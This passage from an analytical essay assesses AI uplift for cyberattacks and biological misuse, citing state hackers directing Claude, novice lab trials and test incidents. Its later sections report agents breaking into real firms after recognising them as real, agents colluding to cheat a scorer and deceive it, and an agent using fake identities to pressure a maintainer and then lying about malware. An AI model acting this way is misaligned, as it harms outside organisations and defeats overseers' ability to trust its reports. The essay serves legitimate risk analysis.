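Success on a range does not show that an AI could beat a company that is actively defending itself. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In May it said that its evidence did not settle how these abilities would carry over to such systems.

Zero Energy only partly addresses this objection. Its machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords.

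Defenders could greatly reduce an AI's success rate. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing the attacker at each of 32 steps, and always stop an attack they notice. Even an AI that never made a technical mistake would then finish only 19% of its attacks, and one that finished 60% of undefended attacks would finish about 12%. The AI's weak skill would be staying hidden, which neither range tests. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

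But many organisations don't have such a team. Haigh notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can try many. At $168 a run, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, so even a low chance of success each time may be enough to get into one.

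Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various hacking benchmarks and that its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the danger. But we can infer little from it about Astra, which came later and solved a much harder cyber range. Publicly released models also have safeguards that AISI's test versions lacked.

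Such safeguards are harder to maintain on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI has found that open models lag the leading models by four to six months. AISI had cautioned in July that it could not tell from its measurement of the lag whether open models would repeat the recent jumps.

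Both ranges also start the AI inside the network. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point inside and one outside, which should show how much the models depend on someone else giving them access.

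## State-backed hackers directing Claude in 2025

When hackers used Claude to break into real organisations in September 2025, no AI model had yet finished AISI's simulated 32-step attack alone. The hackers chose the targets, made the main decisions and checked Claude's work themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group, which the company calls GTG-1002, did this with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. This is probably the clearest public case of malicious people making up for an AI's weak skills, although the comparison with AISI's simulation is loose, since a real break-in may take fewer than 32 steps.

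The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so most of the attempts seem to have failed. The company spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign and banned the hackers' accounts as it found them.

Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress some of the reasons at a December 2025 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The operators kept to the Chinese working day, including its lunch break, and observed Chinese national holidays. Their targets also matched those of earlier Chinese operations. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic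 AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, refers slightly more cautiously to a "likely China nexus". A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The attribution matters here mainly because hackers who work for a state were probably skilled before they had any AI.

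### Who did each part of the work

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. The work was divided roughly like this:

| Phase | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Did very little | Chose the targets, built the software that ran Claude, and got past its safeguards |
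| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once | Told Claude which organisations to examine |
| Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses, tested them and wrote up the results | Read the results and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
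| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed long-term access to other teams |

In the worked model's terms, Claude provided most of the execution and knowledge, while people provided the aim, much of the planning and the final checks. Both provided access. People gave Claude accounts, computers and standard hacking tools, and Claude then collected the victims' passwords itself. Unlike the models on AISI's ranges, it also helped break into the victims' networks from outside. An AI model that is good enough at execution can therefore steal some of the access it lacks.

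The hackers' software also made up for poor long-term coherence, which *Cyborgism* had listed as a weakness in 2023. Their framework tracked each attack between sessions, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a policy memo on the campaign, points out that Claude Code could not have run these operations without custom software around it. Most of the software's components were commercial products or open source.

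This kind of patch takes less effort to repeat than a person's help. A researcher who corrects an agent by hand has to do it again the next time, but hackers can build a framework once and use it on every target. If they share it, people who could never have built it can use it too. The model still has the weakness, but the patch is almost as easy to copy as a skill the model learned in training.

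The approvals are harder to interpret. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. But an intelligence service might want to approve each break-in even if the AI would have made the same choice, because a clumsy attack on a foreign government can cause a diplomatic crisis. Anthropic does not report how often the operators refused a request or changed the plan. If they almost always agreed, Claude was closer to being able to act alone than the number of decision points suggests.

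### Hours of AI work and minutes of human work

Anthropic reports that in one sequence of work, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, using it to get in and looking around inside, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a second sequence, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a victim's database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take.

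If the shorter human times are paired with the shorter AI times, people accounted for about 3–5% of the total time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort across the whole campaign. The difference may be human work that the examples leave out, such as picking targets and setting up the framework.

At these rates, one operator could in principle supervise 18 to 30 sequences at once, if approval requests never arrived together and the operator had nothing else to do. Graham gave Congress a lower estimate, saying that Claude let the group do the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator.

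Graham also said that Claude automated 80–90% of the work people previously had to do. If the remaining 10–20% includes all the time spent on checking, the speed-up formula gives a gain of 5 to 10 times. This is far more than METR's roughly twofold estimate for Anthropic, but METR's estimate covers the progress of a whole company, while Graham's figure covers the labour needed for one kind of operation. Hacking a list of targets is also more repetitive than research, so operators can hand over more of it.

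### Checking what Claude reported

Claude's main weakness in the campaign was unreliable reporting. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to validate its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham added that this took up the operators' time and made the campaign less effective.

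A researcher checking an agent's experiment has much the same job, but it is usually harder because a false conclusion doesn't fail on the first try as a false password does. Claude's mistaking public information for a secret is closer to a research error, since catching it requires knowing what is already public, as with the unoriginal method in the alarm paper. A spy who misses this kind of mistake may report worthless information as valuable intelligence.

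The times that Anthropic gives are hard to reconcile with careful validation. An operator can read a summary and ask a few questions in two to ten minutes, but can hardly check up to four hours of work in detail. The operators may have done more checking where Anthropic couldn't see it. Or they may have approved some false findings, which could help explain why so many attacks failed. The overloaded reviewers at the software company also approved more changes without comment.

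Even a short check can make a big difference when each stage of an attack builds on the one before. Suppose an attack has five stages and the AI's report on each is true 80% of the time. If nobody checks, all five reports will be true in only 33% of attacks. If a person catches nine out of ten false reports and has the AI try again each time, this rises to 88%. The accuracy and detection rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out the risk that a second try alerts the victim.

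This weakness was probably temporary. A computer can easily check whether a password works, so developers should be able to train much of it away. By the spring of 2026, newer models were completing AISI's attack on an undefended simulated network without anyone checking their reports.

### Doubts about the 80–90% figure

Several outside experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's independence. Security researcher Dan Tentler said in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) that he refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than anyone else. Ethical hackers and software developers were reporting only modest gains at the time.

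One possible answer to Tentler is that handing most of the work to AI does not necessarily produce a large gain, as Anthropic's own research shows. Another is that attackers can tolerate more failures than security testers can. A tester hired by a company has to examine that company properly, and wastes the client's money if the AI gets stuck or invents a problem. A group with 30 targets can abandon most of them and still get something valuable.

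In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa describes the campaign as "a hybrid model" in which the AI coordinated the work and people supervised the critical decisions. She finds the 90% figure hard to accept because linking the phases of a complex attack is still difficult without a person validating the results. She also thinks hackers could have achieved similar efficiency with existing scripts and tools.

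Her last point exposes a weakness in Anthropic's evidence. The company based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second, and Anthropic takes this as proof that people weren't directing each step. That inference is reasonable, but an ordinary program can also send several requests per second, so the speed alone can't show how much of the work depended on Claude's judgement rather than on a fixed procedure the hackers had written. Anthropic corrected its post the day after publication because it had first given the peak as thousands of requests per second.

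Anthropic saw only what the hackers did with Claude. If they tested passwords by hand or met to discuss a target, that work would not appear in Claude's records, so the estimate probably understates the human share. The hackers may also have used other companies' models, in which case AI contributed more than Anthropic could see.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects complaints that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same attacker in their own networks. The report also did not name the hacking tools. Graham later told Congress that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with its partners. That may have helped the partners, but it gave independent researchers nothing to examine. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic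 of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published open models itself, so neither company was neutral.

The exact percentage matters less for the asymmetry than it did in the press. Anthropic and its critics agree that people made the critical decisions and that Claude's results needed human correction. If people did half the work instead of a tenth, the campaign is weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to do this alone, but an even better example of malicious people doing what the AI can't. The more serious objection is that Claude may have added little that older software could not. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial, but he thought it new and frightening that the AI largely coordinated them by itself.

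### What the operators could have done without Claude

The operators could probably have carried out every part of the attack by themselves. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a well-funded state or a competent criminal organisation could already carry out each component. He thought lone hackers were much less able to. Graham said the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques.

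GTG-1002 is more like the researcher in the worked model than the skilled attacker, who failed without the AI. A state's hackers mainly gain time to attack more organisations.

Ars Technica asks whether the hackers might have broken into more organisations with traditional methods, since so few of their attempts succeeded. The answer depends on how much labour Claude saved. Suppose that four of the 30 attacks worked. If Claude made the operators ten times as productive, they could have attacked only three organisations in the same time without it, too few to match that result. If it made them five times as productive, they could have attacked six and would have needed to break into four. But if Claude only doubled their productivity, they could have attacked 15, and a success rate of 27% would have been enough. Skilled people working by hand might well achieve that against poorly defended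 networks. Nobody has published the success rate of a comparable group without AI, so any estimate of how much Claude helped is a guess.

Using Claude also made the hackers easier to catch. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack because the hackers were running it through Anthropic's own product. It could then shut their accounts and warn the victims. The risk of being noticed by the developer partly offsets the time a group saves by using someone else's model. That risk would disappear if the group could run an equally good model on its own computers.

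### A less skilled attacker in 2026

A campaign that began four months later shows how AI can help a much less skilled attacker. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group probably motivated by money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These are firewalls, which control the traffic in and out of an organisation's network. The attacker relied on weak passwords and poor security settings, and Amazon saw no sign that the campaign exploited any flaw in the devices themselves.

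Amazon rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. At least two commercial AI services wrote the attack plans and most of the tools, which were so numerous and varied that they would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. With this help, the attacker moved from the firewalls into several organisations' internal networks, stole complete databases of login details, and targeted the backup systems, as criminals often do before they lock a victim's files and demand a ransom.

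But the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated routes. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker could not work out what had gone wrong or find another approach. Asking a second AI service for help inside a network did not solve this problem. The attacker recorded repeated failures in notes, and concluded that one victim's most important systems were "well-protected".

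This fits the worked model, in which a pair fails if both members are weak at the same skill. The state-backed hackers could judge whether Claude's findings were real and decide what to do next. The FortiGate attacker could not do this reliably, so the AI's mistakes and gaps stayed in the plan. The AI supplied plenty of execution and knowledge, which made the attacks broad but shallow.

The evidence is also better than Anthropic's in one respect, because the attacker had left plans, victims' details and the tools' source code on a publicly accessible server. This let Amazon see the human side of the operation and the use of more than one AI service. The AI also did not make up for the attacker's carelessness. As with GTG-1002, though, there is no comparison with the same attacker working without AI. Amazon believes the campaign would previously have needed a significantly larger and more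 skilled team. That seems plausible for the tools and the planning, but criminals were trying common passwords on thousands of devices long before language models existed.

The FortiGate attacker was less skilled than GTG-1002 but broke into far more systems, because the two had different goals. A spy who needs a particular ministry's files has to get past whatever protects that ministry, so one missing skill can ruin the operation. The FortiGate attacker wanted money and did not much care which victims it came from, so when a network proved difficult, the attacker moved on to an easier one. This made up for the missing skill without anyone having to supply it, and it will keep working as long as there are enough badly protected networks.

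## Novices using AI in a biology laboratory

Moving on to an easier target, as the FortiGate attacker did, won't help someone who lacks a laboratory skill, because the same mistake will probably ruin the next attempt too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps such people. Its participants are the closest real counterparts to the invented novice in the worked model, who failed because he and the AI were weak at the same skills.

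### A trial with 153 beginners

The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025 to work on five tasks, which together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless kind of virus that can deliver genes in gene therapy.

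Participants received goals but no instructions. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but they could not e-mail anyone, post questions online or study at home. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

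The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 participants did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the group without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to be meaningful by itself, because the order would have reversed if one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it.

Most people who follow the field had expected a different result. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the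 other group would finish.

### What nine completions can rule out

A null result means that a study did not find a clear difference, which is weaker than finding that there is none. This study had only nine completions in total, so it leaves considerable uncertainty about whether there is a difference.

The study does rule out the possibility that the AI of mid-2025 enabled a large share of beginners to do this work. Active Site had planned for about 40% of the AI group, or 31 people, to finish, and the forecasters' figure implies 21. Only four did, and bad luck can't plausibly explain so large a shortfall.

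The trial can't rule out that AI doubles a small chance of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Both the planners and the forecasters had expected AI to slightly more than double the rate. They badly overestimated how many beginners would finish, but they may still have been right about the ratio. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like this would detect an effect only about 36% of the time if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and about three times in four if AI tripled them.

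Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is reasonable if a large effect means that many beginners succeed, but less so if it means that a low success rate is multiplied. Multiplying a low rate could matter for misuse because many people might try. However, the trial's rates don't show how many beginners could make a dangerous virus, because staff provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Outside the trial, a beginner's chance of success may be so close to zero that doubling it would not change much.

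Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, which was not part of their original plan. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under their statistical model, the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The probability that AI helps at all, under the same model, is 86%. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but AI may not help.

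If AI made beginners 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of the three core tasks, and the tasks were independent, they would be almost three times as likely to complete all three. Hong and colleagues estimate that they were only 1.32 times as likely to do so, again with a wide range. AI probably helped most with the easiest task. The gain was clearest in growing human cells, which more than half of the participants managed without AI. Few people in either group completed the other two core tasks.

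### What the AI supplied and what stayed missing

The AI helped people get started. Participants with access to it requested their first materials sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it met that standard among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The AI group's lead at the intermediate steps might have led to more completions if the study had lasted longer than eight weeks, and a real attacker would not have that time limit.

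The AI group led at every step except the end of a task that involved assembling DNA. Part of that task is planning on a computer, where one would expect AI to be strongest. But Joe Torres, one of the study's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's chats and notebooks to see how much this hurt the group's results. The original study had counted 56 participants as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right approach in their last attempt, so fewer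 people had a good plan and then failed at the lab work than the original count suggested.

The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56, or 21%. If all 60 participants who requested materials had worked from a correct plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This is probably an overestimate, since people who recognised the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice seems to have stopped many participants from completing the task.

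In the worked model's terms, the AI and the beginner were both weak at checking. The AI made a mistake in the plan and the beginner could not see it. Hong and colleagues suggest this is why their results differ from reports of AI speeding up trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Participants who used the AI heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells than those who used it little.

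A written test shows a similar problem. Hindustan Times reports that on a set of difficult virology questions, experts scored 22% on average and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55–61% by themselves. The models tested alone were newer, which explains some of the gap between them and the novices with AI. But the gap also fits the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, where people who were worse than the AI tended to make the joint result worse than the AI's own.

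### Skills that people learn by practice

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice rather than from text, such as noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 work, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people have to acquire it by working, often alongside someone more experienced. The expert's time then limits how fast the skill can spread.

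This is one reason why it might be harder to make up for an AI's shortcomings with human help in misuse than in research. A student whose cells keep dying can ask a colleague to watch her work. Someone making a weapon has to find a willing expert or learn in a laboratory without arousing suspicion, and each extra person involved might go to the police. The trial's ban on outside help reproduces the conditions of a person working alone, but not those of a group that has recruited a biologist.

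The trial gives mixed evidence on how large the barrier is. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. The AI users thought less of the AI's help in the eighth week than in the second, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. But experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, and even participants without AI did much better at it than the experts predicted. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a later analysis that describes the tacit-knowledge barrier as overstated.

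It matters for the future how much of the failure came from poor laboratory skills and how much from bad advice, because developers can train models to give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. Difficulty in asking clear questions is therefore probably becoming less of a handicap for novices, but their lack of skill at the bench will be slower to change.

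### Trained people and Mythos 5

The trial shows that beginners patch badly in physical work. It does not show that harmful work is inherently harder to patch than research, because the participants did ordinary laboratory tasks and had no bad intentions. Beginners using the same AI to make a vaccine would have had the same trouble. Their difficulty therefore protects against misuse only to the extent that people who want to cause harm are beginners.

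Many of those who might misuse AI are novices, but some have trained staff, like the skilled hackers who directed Claude in 2025. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mainly covers how AI could help groups with trained staff. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

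Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having these capabilities, although it says it is hard to be fully confident. A model has "CB-2" capabilities if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to making new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross this threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

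The strongest evidence for crossing the gap came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and their average estimate of 72.5 days would make the teams about 36 times as fast. But there were only six teams, and none did the exercise without AI.

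Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 has not crossed this threshold. It rarely came up with approaches that reviewers found really new, it was too optimistic, and it sometimes carried out plans after spotting flaws in them. The two research papers by Opus 4.8 agents failed because of similar weaknesses. Biologists who tested Mythos 5 also found occasional errors that would have been catastrophic if nobody had checked. In the chemistry tests, the model gave more useful help to people who knew more.

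A trained team can make up for most of these weaknesses. Its members can discard a bad plan, correct an error and supply the original idea, as researchers do for the agents they supervise. The model can then save them a great deal of time even though it could not replace any of them. Anthropic can therefore expect significant uplift and still judge that the model has not crossed the CB-2 threshold. A threshold based on replacing experts gives little weight to help for teams that already have them, though those teams may benefit most.

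### Why both findings can be true

Hong and colleagues measured whether beginners could finish physical work with models from 2025. Anthropic looked mostly at how much a 2026 model helped trained people to plan. The two findings differ in the people, the kind of work and the model, so neither contradicts the other:

| | Work on a computer | Work in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
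| Trained people | Generalists with Mythos 5 mostly outperformed specialists with Mythos 5 | Apparently no public trial |

The figure for beginners on a computer comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covered eight sets of tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites it as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The review also describes older tests that found little benefit even for planning. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 100 participants and saw at most a mild gain, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. If help with planning grew that much as models improved, help in the laboratory could grow too, though probably more slowly.

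The evidence on trained people is weaker than Anthropic's wording may suggest. The company did no laboratory work in these tests, so it does not know whether any of the designs would work. In its main exercise on catastrophic attacks, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift on most steps and the least uplift on acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. Much of this evidence is participants' own opinion of how much the model helped. The trial of beginners offers only limited support for the idea that expertise increases uplift. Participants with more biology experience did not clearly gain more from AI, but nobody had much experience, and the researchers could check this only for the cell-growing task.

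Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models. In September Anthropic reached the same two judgements about the next version, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. In November OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw results from routine experiments, including failed ones. The tasks are close to the checking that beginners could not do, but they test the models alone. Beginners in the 2025 trial benefited much less from their models than test scores had suggested.

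Trials with people are also slow. Active Site's participants received GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and the results came out six months later, when newer models were already available. A new trial would need to include trained biologists as well as beginners to show whether AI's help in the laboratory grows with the user's skill.

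## People who help an AI cause harm without meaning to

The hackers who directed Claude in 2025 knew what they were helping it do. An AI without a knowing partner can still get human help, because people make mistakes and an AI may be able to persuade them to help. During hacking tests in the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. In another test, an agent pressed a stranger to approve malicious code.

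### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude got into the systems of three real organisations during the company's hacking tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened. It began the review in July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a secret piece of data. Irregular ran the test environments involved in all six.

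According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The prompt also put no limits on where Claude could look, and nobody watched the runs as they happened. In one exercise, Irregular gave its invented target company a name that matched a real company's website.

| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
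|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into the company with the matching name in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one of them to go further | Reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
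| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

In the worked model's terms, people unknowingly supplied some access, along with an aim they believed was harmless. The models did the planning and execution. Mythos 5 also got some access itself. It had no account for publishing software, so it went to great lengths to open one.

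The victims had made mistakes too. Claude got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installed new software to check it. None of these people knew they were helping an AI.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models were doing the task they were given and mostly believed it was an exercise. That seems fair for the internal model but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it recognised a real system. In two of the four runs, however, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The distinction matters less for the complementarity asymmetry, since the models broke into real companies without anyone intending it.

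It is hard to say how often this would happen outside a test. Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a low rate, but companies now run very large numbers of agents. On the other hand, an ordinary company does not tell its agents to break into a computer. The testers supplied that aim as well as access, while the careless employee in the worked model supplied only access. Anthropic also ran the models without the safeguards on its public products, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

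According to DHInsights, Meta said in early August that one of its models, like Anthropic's, had broken into another firm's systems during testing.

### Agents that help each other

The break-in that prompted Anthropic's review was much larger. In July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the tasks so that they could cheat.

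Careless people also contributed. Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat. Somebody had also left working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. But the agents got most of their help from other agents.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents in the attack together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a gain from working together would be surprising in the worked model, where a second copy of an AI adds nothing because it has the same scores as the first.

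The copies had the same skills but differed in what they had found and how much budget they had left. An agent running out of budget passed its notes to one that could keep going. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of completing their task, because the others would learn from the result. Any discovery was available to all the agents. After one agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined within hours.

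Sharing discoveries can make a group of agents far more likely to find everything an attack needs. Suppose an attack depends on three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, and the chance that any of 700 isolated agents does so is about 0.07%. If the 700 share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery, and the chance of getting all three rises to 99.7%.

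These invented figures assume that the agents' chances of success are independent, but copies of one model share its weaknesses. The copies can help each other only with tasks that the model at least sometimes succeeds at.

The agents had one such blind spot. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's scoring included no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

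An OpenAI employee could have corrected this mistake in one sentence, but the agents could not, because they had all taken the idea from the same research paper and read it the same way. A scientist and an AI can also learn the same error from the same literature, but copies of one model share nearly all of their errors.

The agents' similarity also removed a possible restraint. If 700 people from different backgrounds had been invited to attack Hugging Face, some would probably have called the police. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, but very few refused. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

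The report discusses the investigation's weaknesses at length. Three people had six days to study more than a thousand very long records, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They often found its judgement unreliable, and they worry that it made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. A large share of the agents also stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. The agents had not found a general way to cheat by then, but they might have with more time.

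The fourth step of the argument for the asymmetry was that nobody knowingly makes up for the weak skills of an AI that acts alone to cause harm. These agents, however, knew they were helping with an attack. The step still holds if "nobody" means no person, but an AI that can reach hundreds of copies of itself is not acting alone in the sense the argument requires. The copies are a good substitute for a person when the model needs more time, more attempts or a stolen password, but a poor one when its own judgement is at fault.

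### An agent that pressed a maintainer

An AI can also ask for help. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a test in which seven models made 122 attempts on two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

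Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had provided the internet connection on purpose, so that the agents could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to complete within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were correct.

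In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When somebody publicly identified the malware, the agent removed the evidence and claimed that it had included the code by accident, according to The Record. It then arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look like independent opinions.

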